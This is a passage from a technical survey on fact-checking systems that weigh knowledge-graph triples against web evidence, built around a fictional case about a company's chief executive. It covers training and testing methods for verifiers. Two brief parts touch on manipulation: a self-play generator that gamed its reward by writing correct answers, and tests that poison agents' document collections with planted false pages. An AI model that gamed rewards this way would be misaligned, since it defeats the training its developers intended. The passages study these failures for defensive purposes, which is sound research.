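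> Sources disagree about whether Dana Reyes is the chief executive of Norvane. An announcement dated March 2026, published in the company's name, names Reyes as chief executive, but we could not confirm that it came from Norvane. Two news items repeat the announcement without adding evidence. A knowledge graph lists Alan Brook as chief executive from 2021, with no end date, and an undated profile of the company also names Brook. If the announcement is genuine, those two sources are out of date. A current entry in the official company register, or confirmation from Norvane through a known contact, would settle the question. We last checked on 10 April 2026.

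The sentence about the news items keeps readers from counting one announcement three times. If the claim goes to a person, the sentence about the register shows them where to start. A real report should link to each source and, if the graph's history is available, give the date the triple was last edited.

A fluent explanation without the sources would be riskier. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, cited in the same study, readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and retrieved passages were the safer aid. DeVerna and colleagues found that fact-checks written by a language model did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. They also found that an "unsure" answer affected readers' judgements, which is one reason to give U a penalty in the decision rule.

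Some systems show conflicts to the model instead of the reader. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR, a system for handling conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory. TCR calculates how closely the question and the text match in topic, how well they agree on the facts, and how likely the model is to be able to answer without the text, then gives the model these three scores along with the question. On a test built from Wikidata facts, it detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for a model that was only prompted. The three scores may help developers find out why a model went wrong, but readers cannot check a similarity score against a source.

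### The risk of false balance

If a verifier answers "conflicting evidence" when a fringe claim contradicts a well-established fact, readers may think the question is evenly disputed. Journalists call this false balance, and a system that reported every disagreement would produce a lot of it. The first AVeriTeC baseline answered "conflicting" whenever it found both supporting and refuting evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that only 10% of those answers were correct, even when the system had the annotators' evidence. Often the evidence it treated as refuting only added context to a true claim.

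Better models reduce the problem but do not remove it, because real conflicts are rare. With Xu's detailed prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 63% of conflicting claims and wrongly reported a conflict on about 5% of one-sided ones. At those rates, the 1,000 claims of the second shared task would produce about 11 correct conflict reports and 48 false ones. A person could still reasonably review those 59 claims before publication, so conflict reports are good candidates for referral when only a limited number of claims can be referred.

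Many disagreements should not be reported to the reader as conflicts. The five checks remove conflicts that are only apparent, and the decision rule settles those where one side is much stronger. If p were 95% for the Norvane claim, the verdict would be "supported", with a note that an older source still names Brook. The face mask claim calls for a split verdict, because the evidence refutes it for healthy people but leaves a narrower question open about some patients with lung disease. A verdict of "conflicting evidence" would make the finding for healthy people look more doubtful than it is.

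Always reporting conflicts would also help forgers, who could turn "refuted" into "conflicting evidence" by planting a single page. An unconfirmed page should therefore count for less when the evidence against it is strong. In the Norvane case that evidence is weak, just an old triple and an undated profile, so an open verdict is fair. If this week's company register named Brook, the verdict should be "refuted", and the report should mention the announcement only as an unconfirmed claim.

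## Training a verifier on its mistakes with conflicting evidence

A builder whose verifier wrongly refutes the Norvane claim can add a rule by hand, such as a time check, or train the verifier on a record of its errors. Gong and colleagues use such training for WKGFC, their agent that searches a knowledge graph first and the web if needed. They name mishandled contradictions as one of the errors to learn from. Several other training methods have clearer results, but none of their developers tested them on conflicts between a graph and the web.

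### How WKGFC improves its prompt

WKGFC's language model stays fixed throughout. Training changes only the prompt that guides the agent's choice of next step. The method has four steps:

1. The agent checks a claim that already has a label, and the system records the whole run. A long run might fetch triples, expand them, search the web and then give a verdict.
2. The agent writes a self-critique, which explains why the run succeeded or failed. The critiques focus on four types of error: gathering too little evidence, stopping too early, taking redundant steps and mishandling contradictory evidence.
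3. The system stores each step of the run as (s, a, o, r, critique). Here s is what the agent had to go on, a is the action it took, o is what came back, and r is a reward.
4. TextGrad, a method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses the critiques to rewrite the prompt.

TextGrad is named after the gradient, which in ordinary training shows how to adjust each number inside a model to reduce its error. TextGrad uses written criticism instead, and a language model edits the prompt to address it. The method therefore also works on models whose internal numbers the builder cannot change.

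The agent's reward for a run rises for a correct verdict and for evidence sufficient to support or refute the claim, and falls for unnecessary searches. Gong and colleagues do not give the weights of these three parts.

The researchers used 150 claims from FEVER and HOVER that were not in the test sets. They ran TextGrad for 20 passes through the runs on 100 of these claims, then chose the final prompts by their performance on the other 50. Fifty claims is a small number for comparing prompts, since the score of a prompt that is right 90% of the time would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

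### A critique of the Norvane run

Suppose the Norvane claim is in the training set with the label "supported". The agent fetches K, searches the web, finds W1 and still answers "refuted". A useful critique might read:

> The agent's verdict was "refuted", but the correct verdict is "supported". The error type is "mishandled contradiction". The graph lists Alan Brook as chief executive from 2021, with no end date, but an announcement from March 2026 names Dana Reyes. The agent read the missing end date as proof that Brook still holds the post. When a later source names a new holder of a post, the agent should first check that the source is genuine and, if it is, treat the older triple as out of date.

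TextGrad could turn the last two sentences into a standing instruction. A worse critique might be that the web is more reliable than the graph, which would fix this run but cause errors on claims where a web page is wrong.

The agent can write a critique like this only if the run contains both sides of the conflict. If it had stopped at K, nothing in the record would contradict K, and the agent could conclude at most that it stopped too early. That could still lead to a helpful instruction, such as to search the web before accepting a triple about who holds a post, but the instruction would not help the agent choose between K and W1 once it had both.

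The label must also be current. FEVER dates from 2018, while WKGFC searches today's graph and web. If an officeholder has been replaced since then, the agent may give a verdict that is true today but contradicts the label, and the critique would then explain a mistake the agent didn't make.

### Whether conflict handling improved

Gong and colleagues report that the new prompts led to "better handling of evidence conflicts". In the ablation, the prompts raised overall balanced accuracy by 2.8 points on FEVER and 2.2 on AVeriTeC.

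The FEVER gain is about 37 more correct verdicts on 1,332 claims, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The AVeriTeC gain is less certain, because five or six more correct verdicts on supported claims could produce it. The LIAR-New gain was one point, equivalent to roughly one more correct verdict on a supported claim. AVeriTeC and LIAR-New are better tests of whether the prompts work on new kinds of claims, since the training claims came from FEVER and HOVER.

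None of these scores is broken down by whether a claim had conflicting evidence, so the improvement could have come entirely from better searching. The training claims may also have included few conflicts, because they came from datasets based on Wikipedia, and Wikidata probably matches Wikipedia on most facts. Gong and colleagues do not report how many critiques were about a mishandled contradiction.

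The labels make conflicts even harder to study. Gong and colleagues reduced every dataset to two verdicts by removing claims without verifiable evidence and counting ambiguous or partly correct ones as refuted. About 343 of the 465 claims in their AVeriTeC test were refuted. If these come from the same 500 claims that *ClaimCheck* used, 305 of which were false, then about 38 of the "refuted" claims were originally labeled "conflicting evidence". A verifier could get all 38 right by answering "refuted" whenever it was unsure.

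The reward has no term for handling conflict, and its penalty for unnecessary searches could discourage the agent from looking for conflicts. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, each web search loses 0.2 points, and a search always corrects the graph's errors. If the graph is wrong on fewer than 20% of claims, the agent would score higher by never searching than by searching every time. Any reward of this kind needs a search penalty small enough that checking the graph still raises the score.

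Gong and colleagues also analysed the system's errors, using three overlapping categories. The figures are percentages of the wrong verdicts on each dataset.

| What happened before the wrong verdict | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped at the first graph result | 64.8 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| It asked for a web search after expanding the graph evidence | 29.6 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
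| It used up its allowed steps | 4.6 | 74.1 | 60.0 | 72.5 |

On FEVER, about 70 of the 108 errors came from stopping at the first graph result. This was the most common failure there, even though the critiques are meant to correct early stopping, among other faults, and some of the training claims came from FEVER. In some of these runs, the verifier may have relied on an outdated triple that a web page would have contradicted. In others, it may have misread a correct triple. The analysis has no category for conflicting evidence, so it does not distinguish these cases.

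On AVeriTeC, the agent made most of its errors after asking for a web search. Conflicting evidence could have contributed to these errors, but so could irrelevant pages or a lack of evidence.

Gong and colleagues report that WKGFC has an average balanced accuracy of 74.3% over seven datasets, compared with 68.9% for FIRE, a system that alternates between searching for text and reasoning about it. But they report two different scores for WKGFC on both LIAR-New and HOVER, and the average uses the higher ones. On HOVER, the score is 72.8% in the main comparison and 69.8% in the ablation. With the lower scores, WKGFC's average would be 72.4%, and its 70.8% on LIAR-New would be below FIRE's 72.8%. On each dataset, the two scores differ by more than the gain from the new prompts, which was 1.9 points on HOVER and 1.0 on LIAR-New.

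### Turning failures into training cases

Developers who can change a model's weights can train it on the cases it gets wrong. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) does this with a verifier that checks each step of another model's reasoning as that model answers a question. Each step must correspond to a single triple that the supplied passages support. If a step fails, the verifier returns the type of error, a diagnosis and guidance on how to fix it.

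To train the verifier, the researchers first had a larger model insert errors into correct chains of reasoning. They then looked for mistakes that the trained verifier kept making, such as confusing similar names or mishandling numerical comparisons. The larger model produced 848 more examples of these weak points, about 7% of the final training set. Adding them raised the answering models' average accuracy by 2.9 points, and by 4.2 points on the hardest of the three question sets.

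The same study gives a reason to be cautious about self-critiques. Five answering models averaged 76.7% accuracy without any checking, 75.2% when they checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the separate verifier. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often failed to find the faulty step in their own reasoning. WKGFC's self-critiques are somewhat different because the agent writes them after a complete run, and the reward records whether the verdict was right. But the reward does not identify which step caused an error. A second model could write the critiques instead.

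The wording of the feedback also affected accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier returned only a diagnosis and 85.4% when it returned only guidance. The two other models tested showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A diagnosis alone, such as "The agent mishandled a contradiction", would therefore probably be of little use to TextGrad, so a critique of the Norvane run should end with an instruction, as in the example above.

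SAFE's data-cleaning method needs care when the aim is to handle conflicts. SAFE removed questions whose passages could not establish the answer, between 3% and 14% of each dataset. For one such question, a passage describes a film director as Palestinian, but the dataset's answer is Lebanon. Removing these questions suited SAFE's purpose, since adding 5,300 training examples from flagged questions cut accuracy by 2.6 points. But the same filter could discard the Norvane claim because K contradicts the correct answer. A builder should remove cases with wrong or unverifiable labels but keep correctly labeled cases in which the sources disagree.

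Kwon and colleagues built their triples from the same passages that the verifier read, so the triples were not a second source. Their "contradictory" error is a reasoning step that contradicts the evidence, not a conflict between a graph and a web page.

### Generating harder cases

A verifier's recorded mistakes become less useful as it improves. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a second model, the generator, to produce new difficult examples. The generator reads a document and writes an answer that the document contradicts or does not support, and the verifier, called the detector, has to recognise it. Both start as copies of the same model and are trained in turns.

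The generator earns the most when its answer is difficult but not impossible to detect. The detector judges each answer ten times. If it catches the error in a share p of those attempts, the generator's reward is

R = 1 − p if p > 0, and R = 0 if p = 0

An answer that the detector catches in two of ten attempts earns 0.8, one that it catches in nine earns 0.1, and one that it never catches earns 0.

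Without further checks, the generator learned to write correct answers, which the detector did not flag as errors. The researchers therefore rewarded the generator only if its answer omitted the known correct answer or introduced a name found in neither the question nor the document. They also penalised refusals and empty replies. None of the ten sampled answers produced without the first two checks contained a real error, compared with nine out of ten produced with all the checks in place.

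Letting the generator change mattered most in the second round. Across 11 test sets, the detector's average F1 score was 82.5% before self-play, 83.8% after one round and 84.4% after two. With a fixed generator, the score rose to 83.3% after one round but fell to 73.6% after two, because the detector was training on errors that had become too easy.

On another benchmark, RAGTruth, a detector that reasoned step by step improved from 72.9% after the first round to 74.3% after the third. Training on human labels helped more. The same base model scored 78.9% after ordinary training on labelled examples without written reasoning, and one round of self-play raised that to 80.5%. For a builder who already has labelled conflicts, self-play looks more useful as an addition to them than as a replacement.

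Yang and colleagues tested whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, which they treat as correct. Conflict between sources would need a different check, because a generated page that contradicts K might be wrong, but the genuine page W1 also contradicts K. The system would need an independent source for who runs Norvane. Without one, it would train the verifier to reject every page that disagrees with the graph.

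### Training on labelled conflicts

Mishra and colleagues trained models on examples that show how to reason about disagreement. Each example contains a question, several documents and a written reasoning trace. The trace first states whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It then labels the set of documents as having no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. It ends with an answer with citations, or a refusal if the documents are not sufficient.

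When a conflict comes from outdated information, as with K and W1, the model should prefer the newer verified fact and point out which sources are old. If W1 is instead a forgery, the conflict comes from misinformation, and the model should reject the false statement and explain why.

A panel of language models wrote most of the labels, and people reviewed them. There were 943 examples for training and validation and 736 for testing. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts of 40 to 1,965 words.

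Training greatly improved the models' decisions about when to refuse. Before training, the best F1 score for refusals under any prompt was 0.429. Afterwards, the worst was 0.826. But a large part of the gain did not depend on the traces. The researchers also trained two of the models on the answers alone, with these refusal scores under the shortest prompt:

| Model | No training | Answers only | Answers and traces |
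|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.796 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 | 0.743 | 0.881 |

The traces added about 0.14 to each model's score. The comparison slightly favours them, because the runs with traces had 3% to 6% more source examples and included separate training on the parts of the trace. The traces also made the output about ten times as long, so each claim takes more compute to check.

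Training did not consistently help the models find the right answer. The share of responses that adopted the correct answer as their conclusion rose in 7 of 12 comparisons with the untrained models, about what chance would produce. For fact-checking, this suggests the method could make a verifier better at answering "not enough information" without making it better at choosing between Reyes and Brook. The documents in the refusal examples could not support an answer, which is a different problem from having good evidence on both sides.

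Supplying the correct conflict label did not help much either. On average, it raised the share of responses that followed the right policy for that type of conflict by 1.3 percentage points, and it barely affected decisions about whether to answer. The label "outdated information" does not show which source is outdated.

The imbalance in the training examples, 136 of outdated information and only 20 of misinformation, may be a further problem. A model could learn to prefer the newer source and be right in most of these cases, but it would then accept a forged announcement as readily as a genuine one. Mishra and colleagues did not test for this shortcut. They also used only retrieved documents, so their results do not show how a trained model would treat a triple that contradicts a web page.

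### Rewards computed from a graph

A knowledge graph is a convenient source of rewards because a program can easily check an answer against it. But when the graph is wrong, a correct answer can receive a lower reward than a wrong one.

Park, Kim and Choi (2026), in *SPARK*, use a graph both to write questions and to mark the answers. Their system builds the graph automatically from scientific papers. A model follows a path through the graph and writes a question about it, then has to answer the question without seeing the graph. With the starting weights, the reward is

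R = 0.5 × answer + 0.3 × path + 0.2 × consistency

All three terms depend on the graph. The answer term compares the response with the entry at the end of the path. The path term is the share of steps in the path that are links in the graph. The consistency term checks the facts in the response against the entries along the path.

If K were in such a graph, "Alan Brook" would count as the correct answer to a question about Norvane's chief executive. A model that gave that answer would earn the full reward of 1, while one that answered "Dana Reyes" would earn only 0.3, from the path term. SPARK trains only on responses that score above 0.5, so the true answer, "Dana Reyes", would never enter the training data.

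The evaluation could miss the same error, because the researchers generated the questions that need three links from a graph and measured hallucination by comparing responses with facts in the graph. Experts reviewed the questions, which gives some protection. On these questions, SPARK's accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 53.3% for similar training without rewards from the graph, and its hallucination rate was 9.1%, compared with 12.7%. SPARK also improved on outside benchmarks, including a rise from 83.1% to 89.0% on questions about charts, so its gains do not come only from matching its own graph.

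Park and colleagues include a repair step that lowers the system's confidence in links that often appear in wrong answers and eventually removes them. This might remove K if the model kept answering "Dana Reyes", but it could also remove a correct link that was difficult for the model. If the model had already learned to answer "Alan Brook", K would no longer appear in any answer marked wrong, so the repair step would leave it in place. The paper does not test the system with a deliberately corrupted graph.

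Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *DeLIVeR*, rely less on the graph for their reward. They train a model to break a claim into questions, which the system uses to search a graph for evidence. A second, unchanged model then gives the verdict. The reward is

R = 0.15 × format + 0.60 × structure + 0.25 × accuracy

The structure term measures how many of the desired question types the set covers, such as who, when and whether anything contradicts the claim. The accuracy term, for which another language model rates the evidence that the questions retrieve, is the only one that depends on the graph's contents.

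A well-formatted set of questions that covers every kind would score 0.75 even if the evidence were wrong. It would also get credit for asking about contradictions, whether or not it found any. For the Norvane claim, the model might sensibly ask "Has anyone replaced Alan Brook?", but a graph containing only K would not hold the answer. The reward encourages the model to ask the right question but does not train it to handle conflicting answers.

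The way the researchers built the graph could also favour old facts. They had GPT-4 extract triples from each dataset's evidence, and people who checked 500 of them found 91.8% correct. A filter then removed entities linked to fewer than two others. This reduces noise, but a new chief executive like Reyes may at first be linked only to the company, in which case the filter would delete Reyes and keep Brook, who has more links.

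With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeLIVeR achieved F1 scores of 83.7% on LIAR, 84.6% on FEVER and 79.7% on PolitiFact, 9 to 11 points above the best competing system. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of questions and found that four worked best, but they did not vary the reward, so the contribution of each reward term is unknown. The system did not search web pages, and the tests did not measure conflicts between sources.

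### Training data for graph–web conflicts

Of the six methods, only WKGFC learned from runs that could include both graph and web evidence, and its developers did not report results for claims where the two disagreed.

| Method | What training changes | Evidence in the tests | Tested on graph–web conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WKGFC | The agent's prompt | Wikidata and web pages | Not separately |
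| SAFE | The verifier's weights | Supplied passages | No |
| Hallucination Self-Play | The detector's and generator's weights | Supplied documents | No |
| Trace-augmented reasoning | The answering model's weights | Retrieved documents | No, only conflicts between documents |
| SPARK | The answering model's weights | Text and images, with questions based partly on a graph | No |
| DeLIVeR | The question-writing model's weights | A graph | No |

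Anyone who wants to train a verifier on conflicts between a knowledge graph and the web will therefore need to collect examples. Some could come from old copies of the graph. If Wikidata records a change of chief executive two months after the company announced it, a copy from before the update contains the outdated triple, while web pages from those two months contain the current fact. An official register can confirm the correct label, so the training reward does not depend on either source. Mishra and colleagues did something similar with text, writing 78 test questions based on older and newer versions of Wikipedia articles.

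The graph would be outdated in all these cases, so a model trained only on them could learn always to follow the web. The training set also needs claims on which the graph is right and a web page is old, mistaken or forged. But if the graph is right in 95% of the training conflicts, a model can get 95% of them right by always following the graph, and training will do little to teach it to examine dates or provenance. With equal numbers of each kind, always following the graph is right only half the time.

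Prompt optimisation is the easiest of these methods to try first, because it needs few examples and leaves the model unchanged. A separate model can write the critiques if the builder gives it the correct verdict and both sides of the evidence. The scoring should penalise a wrong verdict much more than an extra search. If the improved prompt still fails on the same kinds of conflict, the builder can train the verifier itself on those failures, as in SAFE.

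## Testing a verifier for errors caused by conflict

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 test claims have conflicting evidence, and that a verifier gets 90% of the other 950 right. Its overall accuracy is 85.5% if it gets all 50 conflicted claims wrong and 90.5% if it gets them all right, a difference of only five points. Raising accuracy on the conflicted claims from 40% to 60% would raise overall accuracy by one point, and chance alone can move a score on 1,000 claims by about two.

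Balanced accuracy does not solve the problem, because it gives each verdict equal weight and claims with conflicting evidence occur under every verdict. The correct verdict on the Norvane claim is "supported", so an error on it barely changes the accuracy on supported claims, most of which have evidence that agrees. A test for conflict has to group claims by the state of their evidence and score each group separately.

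### Five versions of one claim

A tester can find out whether conflict caused an error by keeping the claim fixed and changing the evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) does this with research agents on 100 tasks. The agent first searches a collection of documents from which it can work out the answer. It then repeats the task after the researchers make a single change to the collection, adding a false document that states a different answer outright. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. The researchers also checked that each task had only one answer and that the false document contradicted the records for the same entity and period.

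Testing a verifier that uses a graph and the web requires five versions of each claim. In this set for Norvane, the check date is 10 April 2026. The evidence is a graph triple, a news item from March 2026 and, in four of the versions, an extract from the official company register.

| Version | Triple | News item | Register | Verdict on "Reyes is chief executive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | Reyes, from March 2026 | Reyes | Reyes | Supported |
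| Only the graph is wrong | Brook, from March 2026 | Reyes | Reyes | Supported |
| Only the web is wrong | Reyes, from March 2026 | Brook | Reyes | Supported |
| Conflict is only apparent | Brook, from 2021 | Reyes | Reyes | Supported |
| Conflict cannot be resolved | Brook, from March 2026 | Reyes | None | Conflicting evidence |

The tester can turn one version into another with a small change. Changing the triple's start date from March 2026 to 2021 turns a wrong triple into an outdated one, which is K from the original example. Removing the register extract makes the conflict impossible to resolve. If the verdict changes between two such versions, the tester knows which detail caused it.

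The register extract makes the test fair, since without it a model could only rely on memory or guess, as in ConflictQA. But the extract also gives the correct side a two-to-one majority, so a verifier that only counts items would pass. Running the same versions again with the wrong item repeated three times detects such a verifier.

The test should also run each version with the claim that Alan Brook is chief executive. The correct verdict for this claim is "refuted" in the first four versions, so a verifier that always answers "supported" fails half of the cases across the two claims. A third claim, that Brook was chief executive in 2023, tests whether the verifier distinguishes an outdated triple from a wrong one. The triple that starts in 2021 supports this claim, while the one that starts in March 2026 does not provide enough information to judge it.

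Fictional facts work well here because no model can have learned them in training. Schuster and colleagues, who also used fictional entities, removed proper names that had a Wikipedia article. Fifty such facts, with five versions and two claims each, give 500 cases. A KG-first pipeline should run on these cases from start to finish, with a private copy of the graph and a closed set of pages. Giving it the graph and web evidence directly would hide the cases in which it stops at the graph without searching the web.

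### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways in which conflict leads to errors.

| Measure | Formula | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under conflict | Correct verdicts / cases | One source wrong |
| Graph-following rate | Verdicts that agree with the triple / verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" | One source wrong |
| Order-change rate | Cases whose verdict changes when the evidence order is reversed / cases | All |
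| Precision of "conflicting" | Unresolvable cases given this verdict / all cases given this verdict | All |
| Recall of "conflicting" | Unresolvable cases given this verdict / unresolvable cases | Unresolvable |

Suppose a verifier always follows either the graph or the web, and is right in 40% of cases when the graph is wrong and 80% when the web is wrong. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy under conflict is 60%. It follows the graph in 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, so its graph-following rate is 70%. A perfect verifier and one that tossed a coin would both have a rate of 50%, so the rate is only informative alongside accuracy.

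The order-change rate corresponds to the "flip ratio" in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which measures how often a model switches between image and text evidence when their order is reversed. A verdict that changes with the order is also probably less likely to be right. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from fact-checking. Their first choice matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

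Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated one run, 32 of 293 verdicts changed. A tester should therefore also run the original order twice, and attribute to order only the changes beyond the rate seen between those two runs.

Precision depends on how common unresolvable conflicts are. Suppose the verifier answers "conflicting" on 60 of the 100 unresolvable cases and on 20 of the other 400. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 / 80, or 75%. If only 2% of the claims it checks in use are unresolvable, precision falls to about 20%. The tester should publish the false-alarm rate, here 5%, so that others can calculate precision for their own mix of claims. The tester should also report how often the verifier picks a side on unresolvable cases, since that does more harm than missing the conflict by answering "not enough information".

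*DRNOISE* adds a measure that separates the effect of conflict from a general lack of ability. It counts how often an agent gives the false answer when the false document is present, using only tasks that the agent solved without it. The small model Qwen3-32B adopted the false answer on 61.3% of these tasks, even though its overall accuracy fell by just 7.3 points, from 13.0% to 5.7%, which on its own would suggest robustness. The equivalent for Norvane is the share of claims that a verifier gets right when the sources agree and wrong when one of them is changed.

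### How many cases are enough

If a verifier is right on a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For 200 cases at 60% accuracy:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. With 50 cases the margin is 14 points, and with 800 it is 3.4.

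This formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is a better choice in these cases because it never goes below 0% or above 100%. Xu uses it for the share of 150 conflicting claims on which models wrongly picked a side. The interval is 22.6% to 37.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 23.2% to 37.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, so these results are not enough to rank the two models.

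The matched cases are not independent, because a verifier that misreads one version of a fact will often misread the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups, using a formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases in the same group. If every group has m cases and results within a group have correlation ρ, the squared standard error is roughly SE₀² times 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 200 cases with one wrong source come from 50 facts, four per fact, so a correlation of 0.3 would widen the margin from 7 points to more than 9.

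A simpler method with the same purpose is to resample whole facts at random, each with all its versions, and measure how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions this way, keeping the paraphrases of each question together. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

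Detecting a difference between two verifiers takes fewer cases if the tester compares their verdicts case by case instead of comparing only their averages. Suppose the second verifier fixes 24 of the first one's errors but makes 10 new ones, a net gain of 14 cases in 200, or 7 points. Ignoring the grouping, that gain exceeds the margin of error for the case-by-case comparison (5.6 points) but not for the comparison of averages (9.4 points). Pavlíček and colleagues give a rule of thumb for small tests: if exactly one of the two systems is right on each of ten claims, the same system has to be right on nine of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With thirty such claims, it has to be right on 21.

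### Following the evidence to the verdict

A builder cannot tell from a low score under conflict what to repair. In their November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from storage to the final verdict. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which has deliberately difficult claims, and 100 from AVeriTeC. For each claim, they saved the search results, the passages chosen for the judge (the model that gives the verdict), the judge's reply, and the verdict after a program had checked that reply.

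In the first part of the study, the stores contained only passages that annotators had selected as evidence, which made searching easy. A single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still made 62 errors on those 228 claims, 56 of them when the judge had the complete evidence.

Many of these errors were unnecessary abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had found true or false. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which the checking program overturned.

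The program applied four rules and changed any verdict that broke one to "not enough information":

- Stance alignment: a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage to which the judge gave the same stance, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- Coverage: for "supported", the judge must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Conflict declaration: if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
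- Attribution review: if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

Over all 293 claims the rules overturned 24 verdicts, with these results:

| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts lost | Correct verdicts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 |
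| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The conflict rule was the only active rule that did no harm. All five verdicts it overturned were wrong, and three became right. This is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 43%. The rule cannot improve the detection of real conflicts, because it only changes verdicts to "not enough information". The test contained six claims with conflicting evidence, all from AVeriTeC, and the system got none of them right. The rules did not cause these failures, because they overturned no correct verdicts of "conflicting evidence". But six claims are far too few to measure this ability, since a verifier with a true success rate of 39% could plausibly fail on all of them.

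Attribution review harmed the results most, partly because a list of words triggered it. For example, the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered a review because "states" was mistaken for a verb of speaking.

Stance alignment did catch real mistakes. One FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found a passage that contradicts this, marked it as refuting and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because of this mismatch, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Five of the 18 overturned verdicts followed this pattern, and taking the verdict from the stances would have corrected all five. When ten models judged a fixed set of passages, the verdict contradicted all the confident stances in 27 of the overturned replies, and the stances pointed to the right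 answer in 19 of those. A better rule would therefore change such a verdict to match the stances, or ask the judge again, before abstaining.

### When the evidence is harder to find

The researchers then ran the same claims against full stores of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER sets and 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy with a single search fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. For claims with annotated evidence, the table sorts the errors by the first point at which some of that evidence was missing.

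| First gap in the record | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Run failed | 4 | 2 |
| No gap, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |

With the full stores, most of these errors occurred when evidence was missing, so a builder who had tested only on the small stores would have worked on the wrong stage. The two columns are not fully comparable for AVeriTeC, because the evidence was the annotators' own answers in the small stores and the pages they had cited in the full stores. Missing evidence also does not prove what caused an error, since another page may contain the same fact.

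The loss on the Wikipedia claims came instead from the 65 claims marked "not enough information". The system got only 14 of these right, down from 49, while errors on claims with annotated evidence stayed at 27. The full store contained pages on the subjects of the 65 claims, and the judge now gave most of these claims a firm verdict. Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were justified.

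The study did not use triples as evidence, but the method carries over to a verifier that does. For each wrong verdict on the Norvane set, a builder can look for the first record that is wrong:

| Stage | Record to save | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Triples and pages found | The pipeline stops at the triple and never finds the news item |
| Selection | Items in the prompt | The register extract is left out |
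| Stance | Stance of each item | The model reads a start date of 2021 as proof that Brook is still in office |
| Weighing | Verdict before any rules | The stances are right, but the model follows the triple |
| Rules | Final verdict and the rule applied | A rule changes "supported" to "not enough information" |

The builder can then correct that one record by hand and run the remaining stages again. If the verdict is now consistently right over several runs, the stage was probably responsible for the error.

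The record should also show whether the system noticed the conflict. Extra detail in one source, or different wording for the same fact, does not count as a conflict in the annotation prompt of *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. Without that exclusion, a verifier would lose marks for correctly ignoring an apparent conflict.

### ConflictScore

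A system that writes a paragraph instead of choosing a label needs a different measure. *ConflictScore*, published in June 2026, checks whether a text takes account of disagreement in its sources. A language model splits the text into single statements and compares each one with every source document separately. If D⁺ is the set of documents that support a statement and D⁻ the set that contradict it, the two scores are:

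CS-C = statements with at least one document in D⁺ and one in D⁻ / all statements

CS-R = average over statements of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Lower scores are better on both measures. Of the five original items of evidence, W1, W2 and W3 support the sentence "Dana Reyes is the chief executive of Norvane", while K and W4 contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 2/5, or 0.4. A document counts as supporting a statement even if it supports only part of it. All five items therefore support the sentence "A March announcement names Reyes, while an older entry and an undated profile name Brook", which scores 0 on both.

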